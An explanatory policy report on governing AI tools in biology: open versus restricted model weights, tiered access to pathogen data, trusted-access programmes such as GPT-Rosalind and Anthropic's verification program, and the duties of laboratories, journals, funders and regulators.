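Reviewers and rival laboratories can test an open model as much as they like, and other developers can build on it. Outside safety researchers can examine its internal activity as well as its output. Few universities can afford to train large models, and Wankowicz and colleagues worry that this leaves much computational research to companies. Open weights save universities most of the cost of training.

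A downloaded model also keeps working if its developer goes bankrupt or a government intervenes. In June 2026, US export controls cut off every user's access to Claude Fable 5 at once. A laboratory with its own copy of a model can also analyse an unpublished drug candidate without sending the details to anyone.

Open weights are less useful to poorer institutions, which may lack the powerful computers and the skill needed to install and run the model. Carter and Butchello argue that a hosted service can reach more people, because the host supplies the computers and a simpler interface. A small hospital laboratory might therefore gain more from a free website than from downloading the weights, though it would lose access if the website's funding ended.

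### Is there enough evidence to restrict models?

The main argument for restriction is that an open release is permanent. Users can remove any screening or watermarking the developer built in, and they can train the model on data the developer left out. If someone later finds a dangerous use, the developer cannot monitor or stop it.

Sceptics reply that nobody has shown how much danger open models add. According to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), an attacker must form a harmful intention, develop a biological idea, turn it into data such as a genome, make a living organism from the data, and grow and test it. Help with one step may add little danger if the others remain hard. The paper urges policymakers to ask for a precise account of how AI would increase physical harm, and to test that account in realistic experiments with proper controls.

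In 2024, RAND, an American policy research organisation, found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. *Ten quick tips for mitigating dual-use risks* (Hattab, 2026) accepts that biological AI lowers barriers to misuse but describes the size and practical importance of the effect as contested.

The RAND result is weak evidence about today's models, because models have since surpassed experts on some biological tasks. It is even weaker evidence about biological design models, because RAND tested language models. A design model may be of little use to a novice but help a specialist who already has a laboratory a great deal.

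Supporters of restriction also point out that a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot take back a released one. This is a good reason to test a model before release, but on its own it would justify withholding almost anything. Delay also does irreversible harm, for example if a vaccine arrives a year late. A restriction is therefore justified only if the model poses a specific danger and would give attackers something they could not get from existing tools. Most scientific models would not meet these conditions, so their developers have little reason to withhold them.

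### Managed access

Managed access means releasing a tool in tiers based on its risk and who the user is. Carter and Butchello wrote a managed-access framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Under their framework, only tools at the lowest of four risk levels should be fully open.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a monitored service |
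|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to another molecule | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | A broad model of proteins or genomes that nobody has tested in experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs gene therapy viruses that avoid patients' existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
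| 4, high | Learned from the genomes of high-risk pathogens and confirmed by new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

A tool may belong at a higher level if it learned from new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything known, or works across many kinds of organism. Ideally, biosecurity experts would help assess each tool, but few academic developers have access to them.

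The checks on users also become stricter with each level. For level 2, the host might confirm the user's email address and institution. For level 3, it might also ask for official identification and look for publications, and for level 4 it would check the project's plans and funding. Companies that sell DNA ask for even more before they fill a high-risk order, often including a biosafety officer's approval.

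Above level 1, the monitored service has looser entry rules than the download, because the host can watch how people use the model and close accounts. Downloaded weights can also leak. If 500 approved laboratories each had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39% (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), and a single leak could make the model available to everyone. For the riskiest models, a service or secure environment is therefore much safer than a gated download, however carefully the developer checks applicants.

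Checks on legitimacy tend to favour established institutions. A scientist at a new laboratory in a poor country may have no institutional website and few publications. Several of the people Carter and Butchello interviewed therefore wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person to decide instead of software. Another noted that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear losing their funding over their research interests. If a US government laboratory ran the service, researchers in other countries might hesitate to use it.

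Small developers may struggle to run such a system. A university group has to pay for computing and legal advice, and the student who checks applications may leave after a year. Many journals and funders also require open data and tools. Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms, which could check users consistently and give peer reviewers full access to the code and weights. Dunbrack could then have examined AlphaFold 3 without DeepMind making it public.

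The framework draws on interviews and a workshop, and nobody has tested whether its checks would stop a determined impostor. It also comes too late for eight of the 13 high-risk tools in the assessment described earlier, which were already fully open source. In February, NTI's Jaime Yassif wrote that the organisation would next define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate the idea. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, plans tiered access to the data and AI tools on its own research platform.

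### Restricting a small share of biological data

Computing power and programming skill are now widespread, but new biological data still come from expensive experiments. The National Academies expect biological AI to keep needing large datasets. Controlling the most sensitive data might therefore work in cases where controlling models does not.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers data that could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi. Level 4, the highest, covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more harmful than their natural forms. The rules would apply only to new data, because existing public datasets have already been widely copied. A related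 article in Science, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of biological AI. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes the proposal's central claim that "responsible governance and scientific progress are not contradictions".

At level 1, a database might record who downloads what and limit the amount. At levels 3 and 4, scientists would send their code to the data in a secure environment, and only results that pass a check could leave. A scientist might train a model there but be unable to take its weights away. Researchers in England already analyse health records in a similar way through OpenSAFELY. Training a large AI model needs far more computing power than these analyses, so Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared facility that small laboratories could afford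 to use.

The proposal is also meant to avoid the faults of earlier research rules. US committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and scientists have found it hard or impossible to appeal. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write specific rules, reviewers would have to meet deadlines, and scientists could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would apply to private companies as well as government-funded laboratories.

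Restricting data could allow more models to be open. If a model is trained without the most dangerous data and those data are hard to get, users cannot easily fine-tune the model on them, so its developer can publish the weights with less worry.

The scheme assumes that a model's abilities depend closely on the kind of data it was trained on, which Bloomfield and colleagues admit may be wrong. They place the strictest limits on data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, but some models can already predict from genetic sequences alone how well a virus will thrive. If models can learn enough from sequences, the levels of restriction will need revision. The scheme would also fail if other countries published equivalent data.

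When a new virus is spreading, scientists need to share data quickly, but the same data may be among the most sensitive. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that causes a significant outbreak. Someone would have to make that decision within days, and the data would stay public afterwards.

### Brain recordings

For some scientific models, the people most at risk are those whose data were used for training. Brain foundation models learn from recordings such as EEGs, which measure the brain's electrical activity. Developers hide part of a recording and have the model predict it from the rest. After enough of this training, the model can learn a new task from very few examples. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that needed only five examples to detect early Alzheimer's disease.

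This could help hospitals that have few specialists. It could also let someone with the weights adapt a model to search for a condition that a patient, or the owner of a sleep-tracking headband, never agreed to reveal.

Some brain recordings come from patients and volunteers who took part in specific studies decades ago. Developers now combine them with data from consumer devices and use them for purposes the original researchers could not have described on a consent form. Hanley and colleagues argue brain data deserve more protection than ordinary text or images, because they come from people's bodies and from settings with strict rules. They suggest that developers think less about who owns the data and more about stewardship, dignity and collective governance.

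Consent affects which form of release is suitable. If a volunteer withdraws, the host of a closed service can delete the recording, retrain the model and replace the old version, but a developer that has published the weights cannot replace the copies other people have downloaded. Models can also reveal parts of their training data, so a secure environment may suit brain models for the same reason it suits medical records. If volunteers knowingly agreed to public release, the case for open weights is much stronger.

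Approval should depend on the purpose and on what the volunteers agreed to, because identity checks alone would not be enough here. An insurance company, for example, is legitimate and easy to identify, but it may be the user a patient fears. Even strict limits on access cannot make up for training a model on volunteers' data without their consent.

### RAND's nine measures

Restrictions on models and data form part of a wider plan that RAND published in August 2026. The plan covers only biological attacks about ten times as severe as the COVID-19 pandemic or worse, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). Its nine measures fall into four groups:

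- managing access to information, including sensitive biological tools and datasets
- making it harder to obtain the materials for a weapon
- detecting signs of misuse early, for example by combining warnings from AI companies, DNA suppliers and government agencies
- deterring attackers, partly through public health systems strong enough to make an attack less worthwhile.

RAND considered six kinds of attacker, from people with few resources to states whose science is close to America's. A lack of information or materials may stop a lone attacker, but a state can usually get both, so other governments have to deter it. Closed weights probably have the same limit. They may stop someone who cannot train a model, but a state with good laboratories could build its own.

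Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, says in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) that most of the dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed". She is more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about drug companies' data, which is already private. But she also wants large public projects to produce data for curing diseases, with tiered access to the datasets most relevant to misuse.

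Several of the measures would be weaker if the United States acted alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. Open equivalents of AlphaFold 3 appeared within months, so a government that starts building these defences only after a dangerous model appears will probably be too late.

### Setting thresholds in advance

An "if-then" policy states in advance which AI ability would trigger which response. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) calls for such clear triggers, arguing that voluntary safeguards are not enough. Experts at a workshop described in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures* also strongly supported the approach.

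In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, which RAND published on December 8, Berke, Haydon and colleagues (2026) match the hazardous abilities of biological models to risk thresholds and policy responses. They include steps that governments can take before a model reaches a threshold. They say that no existing mechanism ties safeguards to specific advances in these tools.

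As an invented example, suppose a government is worried about models that can design working viruses. Evaluators could measure this ability safely with viruses that infect only bacteria. If 4 in 100 designs from the best open model work in the laboratory, the government might set its threshold at 12 in 100. The policy could then have four stages:

1. **Now.** The government pays for a secure hosting service and decides who will judge the results. DNA companies prepare to screen for new kinds of design.
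2. **At 8 in 100.** The developer tells the government and repeats the test with more designs.
3. **At 12 in 100.** The developer keeps the weights private and offers a monitored service to approved users.
4. **One year later.** The government checks whether open models can now do the same. If they can, it lifts the restriction, which no longer protects anyone, and spends the money on DNA screening instead.

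The test has to be large enough to support the decision. If 10 of 100 designs worked, the true success rate could plausibly be from 5% to 18%, so the model might be well below or well above the threshold. With 100 successes in 1,000 designs, the range would narrow to about 8% to 12%, but the test would cost much more. Success with viruses that infect bacteria may also be a poor guide to success with viruses that infect humans.

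A developer could avoid the threshold by never testing its model, so the policy also needs a rule for untested models. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), the National Academies treat biological data as a leading indicator of what AI will be able to do. The government could therefore require a test whenever a developer trains a model on a large new dataset about how viruses behave, before anyone publishes the weights.

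## How are scientists vetted for access to the strongest models?

Under trusted access, a company checks who applicants are, where they work and what they want the model for. For those it approves, it relaxes some of the filters that apply to the public, and relies more on monitoring and on their institutions to prevent misuse.

Vetting gives the company information that a filter cannot get from the text of a request. Suppose, for example, that one in 100,000 people who ask a certain question about viruses means harm. A review that turns away 90% of malicious applicants and admits 80% of honest ones would reduce that share to about one in 800,000 among approved users. The company could then answer these users' questions while still blocking everyone else's.

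Malicious applicants who pass vetting are likely to be trained scientists with a laboratory, who can do more with an answer than most people could. If they could do eight times as much harm, the expected harm per answer would be the same as without vetting. Vetting would still help identify the researchers who lose most when a filter blocks them.

### OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind is a family of models for biological research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for business customers in the United States, and the company opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

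The first version beat GPT-5.4, a general model of the time, on 6 of 11 research tasks in a public benchmark. The gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics also tested it on unpublished RNA sequences and compared its results with 57 past scores from human experts. The best of ten attempts by the model ranked above the 95th percentile at predicting what a sequence does and around the 84th at generating new sequences. Taking the best of ten inflates these rankings, since the best of ten expert scores picked at random would rank at about the 91st percentile on average.

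During the preview, which ended in September, OpenAI's *Request access* required an applicant's organisation to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit. The organisation also needed a process for reporting misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person accountable for safety. It had to restrict the model to people with an approved need for it and protect their accounts. The applicant had to pass a government ID check.

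GPT-Rosalind now has two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a help page for applicants. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier is for "frontier biological work" and has different safeguards. A limited set of organisations in the Research tier can also use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation with Discovery access needs a further review to get Research access.

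OpenAI monitors the Discovery tier more strictly than the Research tier, although trusted access is supposed to make up for looser filters with closer monitoring. This may be justified, because Research users have passed a more demanding review and strict monitoring might keep interrupting legitimate work on dangerous subjects. But if the wrong person passes the review for the Research tier, monitoring may be the best remaining way to notice.

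OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists trust-based access as one of several safeguards, along with biological and chemical ones and the model's own behaviour. Even approved organisations may use the model only for internal work. They may not share login details or build a product that gives outsiders access.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic's equivalent, the Life Sciences Verification Program, began in September 2026 and reportedly offers two kinds of grant. A standard grant covers a whole team and must be renewed every year. A high-risk grant covers a single project, must be renewed every six months, and lifts the blocks on life-science requests. Since November, biomedical research organisations have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2, the latest version of Anthropic's strongest model without Fable's strict biology filter. The reported terms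 predate that release and may have changed.

Granting access for only one project makes monitoring easier. If a team has permission to study one virus and starts asking about another, the company has a reason to find out why. But legitimate research also changes direction, so a team may need new permission just when it has found something interesting.

Frequent renewals let the company notice that a project has changed or that a scientist has left, but they also give it more chances to refuse an honest team by mistake. A five-year project reviewed every six months would need ten approvals. If there were a 5% chance of a mistaken refusal at each review, the project would have only a 60% chance of passing all ten (0.95¹⁰). With yearly reviews, the chance would be 77%.

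### Better tools for defenders

In May 2026 OpenAI started Rosalind Biodefense, which gives selected developers free use of GPT-Rosalind to build defences against disease outbreaks and biological attacks. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* calls the aim "defensive acceleration", meaning that advanced AI should help the people who prevent, detect and respond to biological threats more than it helps attackers. OpenAI also extended access to selected public health and biodefence bodies of the United States and its allies.

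Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first developers, makes software that screens DNA orders by predicting what a sequence does. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is exploring how the model could help it find and test medical countermeasures. CEPI, the vaccine coalition, plans to use the model to develop vaccines faster. These were plans and early trials in May, so they do not yet show that the programme has improved anyone's defences.

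OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* accepts applications from universities, non-profits, government-affiliated bodies and small and medium-sized companies anywhere in the world. It asks applicants to explain the problem, why AI would help, what they will build, how they will work responsibly and how they will share the results. It gives priority to projects with a clear plan for wide distribution.

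Defenders benefit from a head start only until attackers can get an equally good model. For biological AI this may take months, as it did with the open equivalents of AlphaFold 3. A company that screens DNA orders could install better software in that time. A new drug takes much longer. OpenAI estimates about 10 to 15 years from choosing a target to approval in the United States. The head start is therefore likely to matter most for software defences.

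Defenders also need staff, laboratories and money. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the US president's 2027 budget request would cut $356 million from the federal preparedness office and end its programme for hospitals, but spare work on medical countermeasures. A hospital that loses its emergency planner may gain little from better outbreak forecasts.

### A vaccine group applies

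A hypothetical team of eight scientists at an American university is developing a vaccine against a respiratory virus. They want AI to help analyse blood samples from vaccinated volunteers. They also want it to help predict how the virus might evolve to escape the vaccine, so that they can design one that lasts longer. This second task is dual-use, because someone could also use the predictions to make the virus harder to control.

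An application to OpenAI might go like this:

1. **Route.** If the university has an enterprise agreement, the group asks for access through that. If not, the head of the laboratory applies to the Rosalind Academic Plan, which OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced in October. Another laboratory's approval does not cover the group, even at the same university.
2. **Identity.** The head of the laboratory completes the identity checks and shows that she may apply on the group's behalf. An impostor might pass with a stolen identity, while an honest applicant might get stuck because a verification link has expired.
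3. **Purpose.** She describes both tasks, who will do them and who will supervise. The reviewer needs to know enough virology to judge whether the second task really requires a stronger model. A dishonest applicant could copy the description of a real vaccine project.
4. **Tier.** The Discovery tier should be enough for the blood samples. Predicting how the virus might escape the vaccine would probably require the Research tier, and OpenAI could approve the first task but not the second.
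5. **Activation.** On the enterprise route, a verified owner or administrator of the university's account has to accept the terms before anyone can start. The administrator then decides which members get the model. OpenAI warns that one role can grant access even when another has it switched off, so a visiting student could end up with access that nobody meant to give.
6. **Use.** Two of the eight scientists work on the escape predictions. When one of them moves to another job, somebody has to remember to close her access.

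Under Anthropic's reported terms, the group might use a standard grant for the blood samples and a high-risk grant for the escape predictions. All eight scientists could share the standard grant. The high-risk grant would cover only that project, so the group might have to apply again to study a related virus later.

The group could also apply to Rosalind Biodefense. If accepted, it would get free use of the model through a programming interface, which the Academic Plan does not include. But OpenAI does not give rejected applicants detailed feedback, so if the group were turned down, it would not know whether to improve its security, explain the science better or give up. Detailed reasons would help honest applicants, but they would also show dishonest ones what to change. A company could reduce this problem by naming the general area that fell short, such as account security, without revealing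 how it detects lies.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

A thief who steals an approved account gets the looser safeguards without passing any checks. The rule that only people with a defined need should have access reduces this risk by limiting the number of accounts. If 50 institutions each give 40 scientists access, and each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 86%. If each institution approves only the five scientists who need the model, the chance falls to about 22%.

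The company can close a stolen account only after it notices the theft, and an unfiltered model can give a lot of help in an afternoon. Sharing is harder to detect than theft because the real owner keeps using the account and has no reason to complain. A colleague who borrows a password may mean no harm, but the company then doesn't know who is using the model. Approved accounts would also be valuable to resellers like the one Anthropic uncovered.

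Insiders are even harder to stop, because they are the people vetting is meant to admit. The FBI concluded that a researcher at a US Army biodefence laboratory had carried out the 2001 letter attacks, which killed five people. He died before he could face trial. A programme that checked whether applicants were real scientists, worked at a respected institution and had a defensive purpose would probably have approved him.

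Institutions can watch for some signs that an AI company cannot see, such as a scientist who works alone at odd hours or takes materials without explanation. OpenAI's preview conditions therefore put part of the burden on institutions. This safeguard fails if the institution wants the dangerous work done. A military institute could have excellent security, a named safety officer and a full set of approvals for a project that outsiders would consider a weapons programme.

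A malicious applicant can also try several companies. If each of three companies had a 10% chance of approving the applicant, and their decisions were independent, the chance of at least one approval would be 27%. Companies could warn each other about refusals, but then one company's mistake might exclude an honest scientist from all of them.

### Small laboratories and poorer countries

A large drug company has a compliance department, secure computer systems and someone responsible for safety. A laboratory with three scientists may have none of these, even if its work is just as valuable and no more dangerous. It would have to create security and compliance procedures just to apply for access, or rely on a university that already has them.

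Access also depends on where a scientist works. OpenAI's route for academic laboratories without an enterprise agreement is open only to universities in the United States. A university elsewhere needs a suitable business agreement, which may cost more than a small department can afford, or a project that qualifies for Rosalind Biodefense. In May, an Ebola strain with no licensed vaccine caused an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. Buntz reports that CEPI was using GPT-Rosalind in its work to develop vaccines faster, including for this outbreak. The American academic route did not exist then, but even if it had, a Ugandan university could not have used it to analyse its own patients' samples with the same model.

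Some of these scientists could partner with a trusted institution, which could vouch for their laboratory and provide a secure place to work, much as a shared data facility does. But the smaller laboratory would then depend on its partner's goodwill, and might have to give up some control of its samples or ideas. A company could also accept other evidence from new laboratories, such as a video interview and a letter from a national health ministry, instead of a long list of publications.

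### Free access for academics

AI companies also have schemes that make their products cheaper for scientists. Most of these give only ordinary access, so they don't help scientists whose questions the filters block.

Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 one-year subscriptions in August for scientists at academic and non-profit institutions around the world. The standard level is free, and a level with five times the usage costs $15 a month. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* has a minimum of one seat, so a scientist working alone can apply. The company also gives free credits to projects it considers important. By October it had supported hundreds of projects in fields from climate science to mathematics, according to Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*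 describes a similar offer. The free seats in this offer all expire on the same date, so a student who joins a laboratory's plan late gets less time.

| Scheme | Who it is for | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Team plan for scientists | Academic and non-profit scientists worldwide | A free or cheap subscription |
| Anthropic's AI for Science | Researchers with high-impact projects | Free credits |
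| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Academics and their collaborators | Free seats for a limited period |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Vetted laboratories at US universities | Sponsored seats with GPT-Rosalind |
| Rosalind Biodefense | Vetted teams worldwide with a defensive project | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through a programming interface |

A climate scientist in Nairobi would probably get everything she needs from the first scheme. A virologist at the same university could also subscribe for free, but the filters would probably send many of her questions to a weaker model. The Rosalind Academic Plan would suit her much better because it combines free seats with vetted access, but it isn't open to universities in Kenya.

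### Should companies decide?

Gounder (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic report* that no law required Anthropic to block the five biological cases it disclosed in September. Trusted access is also voluntary. Companies set the conditions, judge the applications, and can change their conditions or decisions when they like. Buntz notes that about a week before Rosalind Biodefense began, President Trump had postponed an executive order that would have created a government process for reviewing the most powerful models before release. Without that process, OpenAI set its own terms for government access. But the process would have reviewed models, and might still have left companies to choose which scientists could use them.

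Companies have some advantages in vetting scientists. They know what their models can do, see how people use them and can close an account within minutes. A government committee might take months to reach a decision, as some committees that control access to genetic data already do. But a company's commercial interests may lead it to favour a large customer over a small laboratory, or to refuse a legitimate but controversial project to avoid bad publicity.

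Anthropic has another conflict of interest because it does its own biological research. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* that the company has opened a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area where robots run by Claude will do some of the work, and that in June it began a programme to develop drugs for diseases the industry has neglected. In a test of Mythos 5.1, half of the 12 molecules the model designed to attach to a protein worked, compared with the usual 10% to 15%. Twelve is a small sample, but even a success rate of 25% would be valuable to a drug company.

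A scientist who applies for a high-risk grant may have to describe an unpublished project to Anthropic, which could pursue the same idea. Anthropic says it is not competing with drug and biotechnology companies, and there is no sign that it has used an applicant's plans for its own research. It could reassure applicants by keeping the reviewers separate from its own biologists and letting an outside auditor verify the separation. An independent body could also hear appeals, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for decisions about pathogen data.

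Outsiders would need figures to judge whether any of these programmes is fair. OpenAI's help page and its application page for Rosalind Biodefense explain how to apply, but neither gives the number of applicants, the share approved or the usual waiting time. Figures by country and by size of institution would be the most useful. If a company approved 70% of applications from large American universities and 20% from small African ones, it might be biased, or it might require paperwork that small laboratories do not have. Waiting times also matter, because a team with a two-year grant can plan around a delay of three days, which is about what academics faced for AlphaFold 3's weights, but a six-month delay would use up a quarter of its funding period.

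## What duties fall on laboratories, journals, funders and governments?

AI companies set most of the conditions for using their models, but scientists, universities, journals, funders and governments also have duties. Some of these duties are binding, and anyone who breaks them can be fined or lose a grant or a publication. Others are voluntary and depend on conscience and reputation.

| Rule | Who should follow it | Penalty for breaking it |
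|---|---|---|
| Protein designers' commitments (2024) | Scientists who sign | None |
| European Commission guidelines on generative AI in research (2024) | Researchers, research organisations and funders | None, unless an institution or funder adopts them as its own rules |
| Journals' rules on AI | Authors and reviewers | Rejection, correction or retraction |
| US policy on DNA screening (2026) | Anyone with federal life-science funding | Loss of funding and up to five years without eligibility |
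| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Companies that offer these models in the EU | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### What protein designers promised

In March 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins published ten commitments in *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*. By April 2025, the statement had 186 signatories, including the Nobel laureates David Baker and Frances Arnold.

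The most specific promise is to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. Signatories also agreed to look for risks in their software before releasing it, and to limit the release if they found a serious risk they could not resolve. They promised to report worrying research and help improve DNA screening. The statement also warns against exaggerating risks as an excuse to limit open science.

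The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* describes the commitments as creating obligations, but the statement provides for no auditor or penalty. Each signatory decides how to carry out the promises. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* adds that a scientist's signature does not imply their institution's endorsement. A professor could therefore promise to use only screened DNA while another laboratory at the same university bought DNA from any supplier.

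The closest thing to an outside check is the *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, a public catalogue of the steps developers of biological tools have taken. For AlphaFold 3, it lists a statement about dual use, expert advice, a risk evaluation and community consultations. Readers can see that an evaluation took place, but not how good it was.

Some signatories have done what they promised. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann worked on Microsoft's project to improve DNA screening software. Patrick Hsu of the Arc Institute also signed, and the institute left some viruses out of Evo 2's training data. These scientists might have done the same without signing, and documented safeguards are still rare across the field. *AI and biosecurity* (Zhu, Ng and colleagues, 2024) argued that developers' voluntary promises to evaluate their models are important but "cannot stand alone".

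### Reviewing a project before it starts

A biologist who wants to alter a virus normally needs approval first. In the United States, institutions with federal health research funding must have a biosafety committee to review much of their work with engineered DNA. A project on a computer may involve no DNA, so it can begin without this review. If a student retrains an open protein model on data about viruses, the committee may never hear about it, even if the new model is riskier than most experiments the committee approves.

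The same gap exists when developers release a finished model. According to Bettelheim and Owens, researchers at six universities warn that developers often publish new biological models without basic safety assessments, a practice that would not be tolerated in other life sciences.

US rules for risky laboratory experiments have been uncertain too. In May 2025, an executive order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy on dual-use research and dangerous pathogens. According to Legis1, the Congressional Research Service had not been able to determine as of July 2026 whether the office had done so. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to pass a single law for high-risk biological research. They also want every laboratory to face biosafety requirements in proportion to its risk, including cloud laboratories that run experiments for remote customers.

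Reviewing AI projects need not create much paperwork for scientists, because most projects would need only a short form. Suppose a university has 100 such projects a year. If each team spends ten minutes on the form and five projects then need a ten-hour review each, the total is about 67 hours, compared with 1,000 hours if every project had the full review. The form could ask whether the model will learn from data on dangerous pathogens, what it might do that existing tools cannot, and who will be able to download it. The team should answer again before release, because the model may turn out to have unexpected abilities.

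### Accidents and poorly equipped laboratories

Most proposals for governing biological AI focus on deliberate misuse, but GovAI argued in August 2026 that accidents deserve more attention. It points out that laboratory accidents are frequent but usually have limited consequences, while deliberate misuse is rarer and often more severe. AI could cause more accidents by helping more people attempt advanced experiments, especially in what GovAI calls the "gray zone" of hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories without proper biosafety support.

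In an invented example, 1,000 well-run laboratories each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, so about 10 accidents are expected annually. AI then helps 1,000 new laboratories start similar work, each with a 3% chance. The number of laboratories doubles, but the expected number of accidents rises from 10 to 40. Training and equipment that made the new laboratories as safe as the existing ones would prevent about 20 accidents a year.

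GovAI has four priorities:

- People who want access to AI models with high-risk biological abilities should have to show that they meet biosafety standards.
- A central registry should collect accidents and near misses involving AI and biology.
- Insurers, investors and funders should consider a laboratory's biosafety before they support it.
- Self-driving laboratories should have standards for physical containment, and set conditions under which an experiment stops until someone reviews it.

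These measures would also reduce some misuse. A laboratory that keeps track of its dangerous samples is more likely to notice a theft, and routine safety checks can expose work that someone is trying to hide. GovAI treats biosafety as a foundation for other defences but does not expect it to stop a determined attacker.

Certification is least likely to reach the laboratories that most need help. A hobbyist who cannot get a biosafety certificate may download an open model instead. Certification would work better if governments or funders also offered cheap training and inspections, to give small laboratories a reason to come forward.

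### Rules for authors, reviewers and funders

The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*, first published in March 2024, are a non-binding attempt at common rules for the whole research system. Under the guidelines, researchers remain responsible for everything they publish, including AI-generated text and results. An AI cannot be an author, because authorship implies responsibility.

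Researchers should disclose AI tools that they used "substantially", such as to interpret data, review the literature or form hypotheses, but need not disclose basic help with writing, such as correcting grammar. A team that had an agent analyse its blood samples would name the tool and version and explain how it affected the work. The distinction is sensible, but many cases fall between the two. For example, an AI that rewrites a discussion section for clarity may also make the claims stronger without the authors noticing.

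The guidelines advise researchers not to make substantial use of generative AI when they review papers or grant applications. An unpublished idea might leak through the AI service, and the AI's mistakes could unfairly harm someone's career. The Commission recommends that research organisations monitor how staff use AI and, where possible, provide tools that the organisation hosts or controls. Such tools would reduce the risk of leaks but not of bad judgements. Funders should ask applicants to be transparent about their use of AI and be open about their own.

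Journals and funders can turn similar principles into binding rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, requires authors to disclose AI use and does not accept AI as an author. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) went further than the Commission by banning its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse grant applications or write critiques. In 2025 it announced that it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas, and would limit each lead scientist to six applications a year. The limit is much easier to enforce than the rule on AI-developed applications, because NIH can count applications without judging who wrote them.

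A complete ban also rules out useful help, such as the feedback that reviewers received in the ICLR 2025 trial. A journal could allow this kind of help on its own secure system while forbidding reviewers from pasting a manuscript into a public chatbot.

In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (2025), Yongyuan He and Yi Bu examined more than 5,000 journals and found that about 70% had a policy on AI, usually one that required authors to disclose AI use. Signs of AI writing increased at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. He and Bu also searched the full text of roughly 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 (0.1%) explicitly disclosed AI use.

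Some of the 99.9% of papers without a disclosure broke no rule, because their authors used no AI or used it only for grammar, or because the journal did not require a statement. But surveys find that more than half of researchers use AI in their work, so it is hard to believe that only one paper in a thousand had anything to disclose. Authors have little reason to disclose AI use if they think that disclosure will make reviewers suspicious and silence will have no consequences. The fully AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026 suggest that reviewers do not always follow the rules either.

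Three physics publishers have tried AI tools that check papers' citations, metadata and compliance with ethics rules, according to Aiken and colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology. Such checks can find an invented reference even if the authors don't disclose using AI. Journals might get better results by asking authors for the data, code and prompts behind a finding than by asking whether they used AI on the text.

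Publication forms may also ask about misuse. The form attached to *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) asks whether the authors have safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. They answered that the question did not apply, because their model analyses gene activity in cells and does not design sequences. This seems reasonable, but the authors judged their own work, and the developer of a much riskier model could give the same answer.

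### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Act therefore does not cover a protein model that a university builds for its own experiments. The exemption would end if a hospital began using the model to choose patients' treatments, because research would no longer be its only purpose. A chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT is not exempt when a scientist uses it, because its developer made it for general use.

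The exemption protects academic freedom and spares small research groups the cost of complying with a law about commercial products. The objection is that the exemption depends on the developer's purpose, while the danger of a biological model depends on what it can do, such as design viruses.

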